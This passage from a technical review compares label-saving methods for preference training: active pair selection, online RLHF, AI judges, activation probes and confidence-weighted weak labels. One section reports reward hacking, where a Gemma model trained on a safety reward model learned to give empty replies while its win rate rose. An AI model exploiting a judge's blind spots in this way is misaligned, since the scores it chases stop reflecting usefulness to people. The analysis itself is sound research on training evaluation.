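The same factor appears in the regret bound, where it rises from about 2.7 when τ is 1 to about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a response that is common in the best model can be very rare in the reference, and greedy sampling may take a long time to find it. The theorem describes how regret grows over many rounds, so it doesn't show whether a team with 500 labels would save any of them by measuring uncertainty.

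## Active selection compared with random selection

Choosing pairs at random takes no extra work, so a selection rule has to save enough labels to justify the work of running it. Two studies from 2024 reported saving between a third and nine tenths of the labels. Three studies from 2026 had conflicting results. One found no consistent saving, one needed about a sixth of the labels, and one needed less than a tenth, although only part of that saving came from selection.

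### The savings reported in 2024

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM, which favors unusual prompts and pairs on which reward models disagree, using pairs of summaries that people had already compared for an earlier project. BAL-PM could use a pair's label only after selecting that pair. To predict human choices equally well, it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which appeared only in the test. The reduction on Reddit posts hardly changed when the team based the reward models on much larger language models instead of the original 7-billion-parameter one.

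Selecting by disagreement alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts. The pool held 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 different prompts, and about 30% of each batch chosen by disagreement repeated a prompt. BAL-PM's batches had almost no repeats. Some of its advantage may therefore depend on the pool having six or seven comparisons per prompt, since a team that labels one pair per prompt has no repeats to avoid. The study tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the smaller set of labels would train an equally good chatbot.

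Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a larger saving with simulated judgments. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, a selection rule picked two, and a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro chose the winner. The team used these labels to train another reward model, which then picked the best of 100 new responses to each test prompt. They did not update Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling, which compares responses that might be the best, needed only about a tenth as many pairs to match the performance of 30,000 random ones. Infomax, which picks the pair with the most disagreement, did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind.

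This test puts random pairs at a disadvantage. The user sees only the top response of 100, so the reward model mainly has to rank the best few correctly. A random pair has less than a 1% chance of containing two of the ten best. The result supports active selection for services that choose responses this way, but it is weaker evidence about training the language model itself.

### Random pairs in online DPO

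In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues tested active selection during language model training. They fine-tuned each of four open models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on good responses from a set of 10,000 examples, then ran DPO on fresh responses from the current model. A reward model or a GPT-5 model supplied the labels. With the same number of labels, they compared random pairs with pairs chosen by a form of Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO rewards.

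The table shows some of the results, each an average of three runs. Win rates are against the model before DPO, and the benchmark columns give the change, in percentage points, on seven standard tests.

| Prompts, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
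| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

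On the harmlessness prompts, active and random selection each had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of model and judge. On UltraFeedback's general requests, random selection had the higher win rate in six of nine combinations, including all three with GPT-5 judges, where it led by four to seven points. In two of those three, the model trained on actively selected pairs won slightly fewer than half of its comparisons with the same model before training.

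Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of selecting, labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The paper calls this 20-fold increase hard to justify, which is true when the labels come from a machine. The extra time would hardly matter with human labels. Even on a processor rented at $10 an hour, it costs about 48 cents per cycle, while a batch of 64 human comparisons at 67 cents each costs $43. For a team paying annotators, the problem is that the actively selected pairs were no better than randomly selected ones.

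Oh and colleagues caution that they tested only one active rule, used no model above 7 billion parameters, and used two datasets that don't isolate code or long reasoning. The choice of rule may matter most. The rule's second stage selects pairs whose winner the model already predicts confidently, so the result isn't evidence against rules that select pairs on which reward models disagree.

### Win rates that rise as the model gets worse

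Some of the highest win rates in the study came from damaged models. In one run, Gemma-2B trained on labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety. Its replies averaged 206 characters before DPO, but 10 of 16 sampled replies were empty after 200 steps, and all 16 were empty after 500. The win rate meanwhile rose from 50% to more than 70%. Beaver probably scored empty replies highly because they can't contain anything harmful.

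Training on labels from DeBERTa, the weakest judge, led to other failures. One Llama model, asked what naphthalene does, replied that an election had not been rigged. A judge's errors can put finished models in the wrong order, and when the judge also supplies the training labels, they push the model towards whatever the judge overrates. Reading a few dozen replies after each round would have exposed these failures with very little effort.

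Active selection looked better than random selection in one respect: it preserved more of Gemma-2B's benchmark performance. On the harmlessness prompts with Beaver as judge, the model lost an average of 9.6 benchmark points with random pairs and none with actively selected pairs. With DeBERTa as judge, it lost 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. The paper suggests that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models.

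The evidence for this is limited. With Beaver, the standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points. Two runs near zero and one at −29 would give almost exactly that average and spread, so the difference between the methods may be due to a single collapsed run. Selection didn't prevent collapses on UltraFeedback. With DeBERTa as judge, the Llama model lost 9.4 points on average with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

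### Choosing between answers from 30 models

Melikidze and colleagues had their selection rules choose from a much more varied set of answers. For every prompt, 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote an answer. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted the quality of the answers, a rule picked two, and the language model Qwen3-235B scored both to decide which was better. The ensemble trained on the new labels after every 64 prompts. The team used each finished dataset of about 60,000 pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

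The table shows improvements over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality gap is the difference between the judge's average scores for the chosen and rejected responses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Selection rule | Quality gap | Four benchmarks after DPO | The same without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.036 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
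| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.019 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.083 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.067 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.052 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen over small Qwen | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.077 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, did worse than random selection here. It found excellent responses but paired them with each other, so DPO learned little from the contrast. MaxMinLCB had the same problem. DRTS and DeltaUCB instead choose pairs with a large difference in quality, and both improved the model more than twice as much as random pairs did.

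DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed far fewer labels than random selection. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either method produced a better model than DPO on 60,000 random pairs, which makes the selected pairs at least 6 to 12 times as label-efficient. Reward models gained much less, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, an improvement of 1.5 times. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward model has to rank middling answers as well as the extremes, for which variety matters more than a large quality gap between the answers in a pair.

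Comparing the best and worst of all 30 answers gave the largest gap but no better results, and the judge had to score 30 answers per prompt instead of two.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for the success of large gaps. They propose that preference training can work even when both responses are poor, as long as one is better than the other. Let μ(x, y) be the usefulness of response y to prompt x. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with μ(x, chosen) > μ(x, rejected) that meet two conditions:

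- The chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it harms the model or at best doesn't help.
- Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response.

A simple test defined usefulness as the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings in both answers left it close to the original, at 6.1. The model learned from the preferences whether to write more or fewer headings, but the pairs didn't show it when to stop.

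The effect on general ability was much smaller. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the preferred answers of weaker models lowered its score to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. It scored 64.3 after training to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model, and 63.2 after training on the reverse preference.

If the quality gap between two answers is what matters, a team may be able to create one without any annotation. Geng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and its 1.5-billion-parameter version answer the same prompts, and always labeled the larger model's answer as better. Some of these labels are wrong, but the larger model is better on average. A model trained with DPO on these pairs matched the official Tülu 3 model across 11 benchmarks. The official recipe used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o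 annotation.

Melikidze and colleagues used the same idea as a baseline, always preferring Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's. This baseline used no labels and had the highest average score after DPO of any method they tested. A team that only wants a generally better chatbot should therefore compare active selection with this baseline as well as with random pairs.

A reward model trained on the baseline's pairs improved by only 0.100, about a third as much as with random pairs, perhaps because the baseline's pairs contained answers from just two models. Model size also can't represent a preference that is particular to one team. If a tenants' charity wants its model to recommend a lawyer only after other options have failed, there is no reason to expect the larger Qwen model to follow that policy more often than the smaller one.

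### How far the large-gap result extends

Much of the average improvement comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chat answers. DRTS raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.259 and the school mathematics score by 0.055. Its lead over random selection across all four benchmarks is 0.081, and AlpacaEval accounts for 56% of that lead. Without AlpacaEval, DRTS still improves the model more than twice as much as random pairs do, but the label-free Qwen baseline falls slightly behind DRTS.

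The published gains are also a little high. When the team repeated the selection and training with five random seeds, DRTS averaged +0.114 and DeltaUCB +0.101, instead of +0.127 and +0.120. Both still did far better than random selection after DPO. On the reward model benchmark, however, they averaged +0.277 and +0.282, almost the same as the single result for random selection, +0.278. The repeats may have used the settings tuned for DPO instead of those tuned for reward models, but the advantage for reward models is still uncertain.

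Changing the training algorithm also reduced the benefit of active selection. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length, random pairs improved the average by 0.166, DRTS by 0.181 and DeltaUCB by 0.175. These differences are about as large as the variation between seeds. However, random pairs reached this level only with a large dataset, so selection may still help a team with a few thousand labels.

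Selection can also badly harm a model when the selection rule doesn't suit the training method. With IPO, another alternative to DPO, training on the infomax pairs reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 75.8% to almost zero.

The most useful test for other teams varied the set of models that wrote the answers. DRTS chose the pairs each time.

| Models in the pool | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|
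| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

When it used only large models, DRTS did worse than choosing random pairs from the full pool. Large models rarely wrote an answer bad enough to provide a strong contrast. A team can still save most of the computation by using ten very different models, as long as some of them are weak.

The selection rules also depended on existing preference data, because the ensemble took its features from a Skywork reward model trained on millions of preference pairs. The sixfold reduction counts only new labels. In a language or specialist field that those pairs don't cover, the ensemble may predict quality less accurately and find fewer useful quality gaps.

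### Updating the model after every batch

Asghari and colleagues combined selection with frequent updates to both the reward model and the language model. They compared four algorithms on Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model:

- *Offline RLHF* collects all labels on responses from the original model, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model.
- *Periodic RLHF* works in stages. After every 400 batches of 64 labels, the latest language model writes the responses for the next stage, and the team retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far.
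- *Online RLHF* updates both models after every batch of 64. The current model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them at random.
- *Information-directed exploration* does the same, but the judge compares the two responses on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.

Information-directed exploration needs fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000, but part of this tenfold saving comes from online updating. The last two algorithms are nearly the same except for selection, so the difference between their results shows how much selection contributes. The researchers conclude that online updating and selection each bring very large gains, but they give a ratio only for the two together.

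The gains from online updating and from selection multiply. If online RLHF with random pairs had needed 50,000 labels, online updating would account for a factor of four and selection for a factor of 2.5. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

The comparison also doesn't test collecting labels in a few small rounds, which is the schedule a small team would most likely use. Periodic RLHF updates the language model every 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still the same as offline RLHF. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the tenfold saving a team would get if it collected 20,000 labels in, say, five rounds of 4,000.

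Online RLHF had a problem of its own. In earlier versions, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. When the reward model gives response Y a probability p of beating response Y′, the language model's update for Y is proportional to

p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number. Suppose p is 0.8. Without the nudge, training pushes the better response up with a strength of 0.3 and the worse one down with a strength of 0.3. If ε is 0.02, the strengths become 0.32 and 0.28, so the pair as a whole receives a slight push upwards. One plausible reason this helps is that pushing a response down can move its probability to text nobody has judged, as in Tajwar and colleagues' artificial problem. The nudge makes the model slightly favor responses it has actually written. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier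 version also avoided the collapse, but with worse results.

The reward model was essential too. A language model updated directly from the labels did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF. After each batch of 64 comparisons, the reward model let the language model train on the labelled pairs, other pairs from the same prompts, and new responses to 64 more prompts. In DPO, a label directly affects only its own pair.

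### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

The projected thousandfold gain depends on the formula that Asghari and colleagues fitted to both learning curves, w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b). Let a₀ and b₀ describe the offline baseline and a₁ and b₁ the new method. If the two reach the same win rate with n₀ and n₁ labels, then

(n₀/a₀)^(−b₀) = (n₁/a₁)^(−b₁)

Solving for n₀ and dividing by n₁ gives the gain in efficiency:

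n₀/n₁ = C · n₁^(b₁/b₀ − 1), where C = a₀ / a₁^(b₁/b₀)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is always a₀/a₁. If b₁ is even slightly larger than b₀, the gain grows without limit as the number of labels increases.

The projected gain is very sensitive to the exponents. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₀. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230, and if it were 1.5, the gain would be about 70. With a ratio of 2.2, the gain at 1 billion labels would be more than 3 million.

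The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. The win rate here is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response, so it approaches 100% only if the difference in rewards keeps growing. If the new method levels off before that, its gain stops growing.

The judge in all these experiments was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It both labelled the training pairs and scored the final models, so a response that it rated highly but a person would dislike counted as an improvement. The judge's choices also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward model being trained assumed, whereas human annotators' choices follow it less closely.

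### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Melikidze and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | current model's responses | answers from 30 models | 16 responses from the current model |
| Training | online DPO | mainly DPO on a finished dataset | reward model and language model updated together |
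| Selection | high entropy, then large DPO reward gap | large predicted quality gap | most disagreement between reward models |
| Budget | based on 10,000 examples | 5,000 to 60,000 pairs | under 20,000 labels against 200,000 |
| Judge | several reward models and GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Result against random pairs | no consistent gain | matched with about a sixth of the labels | no separate ratio |

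Individual studies have tested some of these differences. The candidate pool matters for large-gap rules, since DRTS lost its advantage when all the answers came from large models. The selection rule matters too, because on the same 30-model pool some rules beat random pairs by a wide margin and others did worse. Switching from DPO to SimPO nearly removed the difference. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the choice of judge also affected which method came out ahead. On harmlessness, selected pairs had the higher win rate for all three models when Beaver was the judge, but for none when GPT-5-mini was.

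Other explanations are conjecture. Oh and colleagues suspect that responses from the current model are already so informative that selection adds little. But selection helped in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, where the candidates also came from the current model. The reward model may explain the difference, because it can apply the information in a well-chosen label to many other responses, while DPO can't. Testing this would require running the same selection rule on the same candidates with both kinds of training.

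None of these studies tested DRTS or DeltaUCB on responses from a single current model. Such responses are usually similar in quality, so the pool may be more like one drawn from the 15 largest models than one drawn from all 30. A team that samples only from its own model should expect less than the sixfold gain, and could add responses from a much weaker model to widen the quality gaps in the pool.

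The large-gap results also seem to conflict with Zhao and Jun, who argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label. But their goal is to learn which response wins in every pair, while DPO needs a clear example of what to prefer. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB selected near-ties, which made poor training data for both reward models and DPO. These were only near-ties between excellent answers, however, so this wasn't a fair test of Zhao and Jun's rule.

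Pairing evenly matched items works well in simulations of ranking a fixed set. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, gave 100 items hidden scores and tried to recover them from simulated comparisons. Their best method, which borrows from chess tournaments, works in rounds and pairs items whose outcome is hardest to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. At 2,500 comparisons, each item appears about 50 times. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of responses, and annotators usually see each one once, so a reduction of this size is unlikely to carry over to training. The result is more relevant to a team choosing among 100 candidate prompts.

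### Evidence from human annotators

None of these experiments used paid annotators to label pairs as an algorithm selected them. Melo and colleagues came closest, using existing human labels. The other language model experiments used reward models or language models as judges.

Results with human labels were less encouraging in one study outside language models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods that learn rewards for simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot hand. The main experiments use a perfect judge that always prefers the movement with the higher total reward. When the researchers switched to labels from crowdworkers, no method predicted the labels well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. The researchers designed their own method for a single annotator and left disagreement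 between annotators to future work. The crowdworkers had also labelled the data beforehand, so this wasn't a live test.

Disagreement between people may favor large-gap rules, since labels on close calls are less reliable. Simulators reproduce some of this noise. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, the simulated rater gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time. But simulators don't reproduce the errors of an annotator who always prefers the longer answer or stops reading carefully after an hour.

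Live annotation also makes frequent updates difficult because annotators have to wait between rounds, and collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, but the selection would rely on older predictions.

A small team could run a useful live test within its normal budget. It could draw two random sets of prompts from the same pool, have annotators label random pairs for one and selected pairs for the other, and train a model on each. People who don't know which model wrote which answer could then compare the two on 400 new prompts. The standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the test could detect an advantage as large as the biggest in these studies, but not one of two or three points.

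## Extending a few human labels with machine labels

Active selection reduces the number of pairs that people label. A team can reduce it further by letting a machine label most of the pairs while annotators instruct, train or correct the machine. Teams commonly do this in four ways.

| Who labels most of the pairs | What people still supply |
|---|---|
| A strong general-purpose model | a task description, criteria for a good response, and some labels to check the model's choices |
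| A strong model, except on pairs it finds hard | the same, plus labels for the hard pairs |
| A small model trained on human labels | a few hundred to tens of thousands of labels |
| A model that applies written principles | the principles, and labels for whatever they don't cover |

### A strong model as the judge

In the simplest arrangement, a team gives a strong language model two responses and the criteria for judging them, and asks which is better. As Liu and colleagues explain, the probability that this judge prefers a response replaces the probability that people prefer it. The rest of training stays the same, so the trained model learns the judge's preferences wherever they differ from people's.

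*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and of AI feedback as the opposite. People often disagree with one another, while a model tends to repeat the same mistakes. The paper also summarizes a 2024 comparison of models trained on each kind of feedback. Human evaluators had no significant preference between the models on summaries and helpful dialogue, but rated the one trained on AI feedback as more harmless.

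A team can check a judge before relying on it by comparing its labels with a small set from the team's own annotators. If the two agree on 75% of 200 pairs, the standard error of that figure is about three percentage points.

### Written principles

Early work on AI feedback relied on written rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two projects from 2022. In Constitutional AI, a model used a list of principles to criticize responses and choose between them, which reduced the need for human labels on harmlessness. The Sparrow project broke good behaviour for a dialogue agent into separate rules and collected human judgments targeted at them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that AI feedback also worked when the judge and the model in training had the same starting point, so the judge doesn't have to be a stronger model. But the basic method sometimes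 made answers less correct, and later work combined AI and human feedback to prevent this.

Today teams usually write the principles as criteria in the judge's prompt. One sentence can replace many comparisons if a team can put its preference into words. For example, a tenants' charity could write "recommend a lawyer only after other options have failed", whereas annotators might need hundreds of labels to convey the same policy. The charity would still need some labels to check that the judge applies the rule correctly.

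### Sending people the hard cases

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, divide the work between GPT-4o and human annotators. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to compute each pair's margin in favour of GPT-4o's choice.
3. Pairs with large positive margins keep their labels. Where the margin is strongly negative, the reward model firmly contradicts GPT-4o, and the software reverses the label. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
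4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels that look most reliable. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
5. The final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The team tested this on HH-RLHF, a public set of 161,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and on 93,000 comparisons of TL;DR summaries. They used existing human labels instead of collecting new ones. The method used human labels for 6% of the first dataset (about 9,700 labels) and 7% of the second (about 6,500). At 67 cents each, these labels would cost roughly $6,500 and $4,400.

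The table gives win rates against the SFT model after DPO on each set of labels, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels were almost as good as human ones for summaries but brought no improvement on HH-RLHF. Adding human labels on hard pairs gave the best result on both datasets. In a test starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Most of this gain depended on repeating the human labels and dropping doubtful machine labels. Without these two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

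However, the "human" labels in this experiment were better than any a team could buy. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels. They then reversed every label that this model disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and used the result as the ground truth. Each of the 9,700 labels therefore contained information from all 161,000 original labels. DPO on the original HH-RLHF labels gave a win rate of only 51.0%.

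The researchers made this change because annotators' mistakes were mixed in with the hard pairs, and the method would have carried those mistakes into every later round. A team with real annotators would face the same problem, so it should expect to need more than 6% and to gain less over random pairs.

Routing can also send work from one model to another. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores most responses with a reward model and sends uncertain cases to an LLM judge that uses more compute. This saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of human labels.

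### A probe trained on 500 pairs

A strong judge is of little use if it doesn't share the preferences of the people a model will serve. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) derive labels from the activations of the model they are training, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces as the model reads text. They found that the average activations for preferred and rejected responses differ, even in models that have had only pretraining.

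Their method uses this difference as follows:

1. People from the target group label up to 500 pairs.
2. The model reads each prompt with each of its two responses. The software records the activations h at the last token, from layers just past the middle of the model.
3. A linear probe, f(h) = σ(Wh + b), learns to give preferred responses a score near 1 and rejected ones a score near 0. This takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.
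4. The probe scores both responses in each of about 50,000 unlabelled pairs and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred.
5. The model trains on these labels with DPO or a similar method.

The probe chose the human-preferred response in 58% to 62% of HH-RLHF pairs, which is only a little better than chance, but two people judging the same pair agree only about 63% of the time. When asked directly which response was better, no model beat chance by more than about one percentage point on this dataset. On Nectar, where the differences between responses are clearer, a 14-billion-parameter model was right 90% of the time when asked, while the probes reached 75% to 80%. A team with a capable judge model and ordinary preferences may therefore not need a probe.

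To compare two methods on the same labelling budget, Galatolo and Beloucif trained one copy of each model with DPO on 500 labelled pairs and another on 50,000 pairs labelled by a probe that had learned from the same 500. A Qwen model then compared the two copies' answers to 500 HH-RLHF prompts, either picking the better answer or calling a tie.

| Model | Directly trained copy better | Probe-labelled copy better | Probe's lead in points |
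|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 30.4% | 27.6% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.4% | 33.8% | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.2% | 41.2% | +11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6% | 38.0% | +0.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 28.6% | 47.0% | +18.4 |

The probe did better for four of the five models, but only the differences for Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B are too large for chance to explain easily.

With 1,000 labels, direct training still trailed the probe for every model except Gemma, but with 2,500 it was ahead for all five. So with DPO, 500 labels and a probe do as well as between 500 and 2,500 labels used for direct training, which makes the probe at most five times as label-efficient.

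The paper's larger claim is that the method remains competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many labels. This does not hold with DPO, where a model trained on 50,000 original labels won more comparisons than the probe-labelled one in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The claim rests mainly on IPO, the DPO alternative that failed so badly with infomax pairs. With IPO, the probe-labelled model beat the fully labelled one in eight of 15 combinations, but on Nectar and UltraFeedback it also lost to a model trained on random labels in all ten combinations. If random labels produce a better model than informative ones, the training itself has probably gone wrong, and its results are little evidence about the quality of the labels.

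A small human evaluation seems to support IPO. People preferred the probe-labelled Llama 3.2 3B to the fully labelled one in 76% of comparisons and the reverse in 19%. But the evaluation split 250 comparisons among six such pairs of models, so each percentage is based on about 40 judgments. The result also conflicts with the Qwen judge's evaluation, in which the same probe-labelled model won 34% of comparisons and lost 45%.

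DPO worked better when training allowed for the probe's errors through label smoothing, which treats each label as having a fixed chance of being wrong. With that chance set to 40%, close to the probe's real error rate, the smallest model lost to the fully labelled one 33% of the time, down from 63%. This is worth trying for a team that uses machine labels with DPO, since it costs nothing.

### Groups whose tastes differ

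Galatolo and Beloucif also looked at PRISM, which records its annotators' ages and locations. On standard datasets, alignment training usually moved the activations for preferred and rejected responses further apart, but on PRISM it moved them closer together or removed the difference. The researchers infer that models aligned to mainstream preferences work poorly as judges for groups with other preferences.

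This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from distances between activations, not from asking the aligned models to judge PRISM pairs. In a follow-up test, a probe trained on 500 labels from Africans aged 18 to 24 labeled about 27,000 PRISM pairs. In six of eight settings, the model trained on these machine labels gave answers closer to the ones this group had preferred than did a model trained directly on all the group's labels. Closeness was measured by the similarity of embeddings, which reflect topic and style more than whether the group would like the answer.

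A team serving such a group can act on the finding at little cost by training its probe on a pretrained or lightly fine-tuned model instead of a finished chatbot, and by checking any outside judge against the group's own labels.

### Weak models that report their confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use a whole small language model as the annotator. They turn a model with 125 million or 500 million parameters into a reward model by training it on part of a human-labelled dataset. It then labels the remaining pairs, and a larger model trains on those labels. Each pair's loss is multiplied by a confidence weight:

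C = 2 · [σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) − ½]

A pair with a reward difference of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10, so it hardly affects training, while a pair with a difference of 3 gets a weight of 0.91. Weighting pairs this way worked better than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40%, and it doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

With the weak model trained on 30% of the human labels, the confidence-weighted version scored 1 to 12 points higher than DPO trained on all of them in seven of eight tests. In another test, using 20% of the labels gave a score of 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for the full set, but that difference is far too small to trust from a single run.

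Twenty percent of HH-RLHF is about 34,000 labels, which would cost nearly $23,000 at 67 cents each. The study therefore provides little evidence about budgets of a few hundred or a few thousand labels.

The weak models' labels work surprisingly well, given that they match the human ones only 63% to 69% of the time. This may be partly because a reward model averages over many annotators, which removes some of their individual noise. The scoring may also have helped. The score is the share of prompts on which another reward model rates the trained model's response above the SFT model's. The two conditions used different SFT models, one trained on responses chosen by people and the other on responses chosen by the weak model. If the researchers compared each trained model with its own SFT model, as their description suggests, a higher score could partly reflect a worse SFT model.

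### How many weak labels equal a good one

Whether inaccurate labels are a bargain depends on the kind of errors they contain. For random errors, the formula that Cai and Li use for inattentive users gives an answer. If a share p of careful judges prefers response A, an annotator with attentiveness η picks A with probability

½ + η · (p − ½)

On a pair where all careful judges agree, p is 1 and the annotator is right with probability ½ + η/2. An annotator who is 75% accurate on such pairs has an η of 0.5, and one who is 90% accurate has an η of 0.8.

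Suppose the charity wants to learn whether tenants prefer answers that begin with the conclusion, and 55% of them do. The last column shows how many labels the charity needs to distinguish 55% from an even split by two standard errors.

| Accuracy on clear pairs | η | Labels favouring conclusion first | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 55.0% | 400 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 54.0% | 625 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 52.5% | 1,600 |

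One label with 90% accuracy is worth (0.8 / 0.5)² = 2.56 labels with 75% accuracy, where 0.8 and 0.5 are the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones. If a machine label costs two cents, 2.56 of them cost about five cents, compared with 67 cents for a human comparison, so the cheaper labels are the better buy when errors are random.

The ratio is higher if the charity needs the right answer on one particular clear-cut pair. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of five labels that are each 75% accurate is right 90% of the time, so it takes five weak labels to match one good one. But asking the same model five times mostly repeats its mistakes, and using different models may not help much. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or prompts can be near copies of one another, in which case another vote adds almost nothing.

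### Why bias doesn't average out

Suppose the charity has 10,000 pairs, and 1,000 of them contrast a short, complete answer with a padded one. Tenants prefer the short answer in 70% of these. One machine judge always picks the padded answer but labels the other 9,000 pairs correctly. It makes 700 errors, so its overall accuracy is 93%. Another judge makes random errors and is only 75% accurate on clear pairs.

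By the formula above, the 75% judge picks the short answer 60% of the time, so training on its labels still produces the right preference, though a weaker one. Training on the 93% judge's labels produces the wrong preference, and a million more of those labels would strengthen it.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the general result for the training gradient. If all the labels come from a machine, the average squared error of the gradient is

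B² + s²/N

where B is the machine's bias, s² is the variance from one pair to the next and N is the number of pairs. More labels shrink the second term but leave B² unchanged.

### Using human labels to measure the bias

Mixing a few human labels into a large set of machine labels doesn't generally remove the bias either, according to Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Their version of DPO has the machine label the human-labelled pairs as well. The difference between the two sets of labels on those pairs provides an estimate of the bias, which the method subtracts from the training loss:

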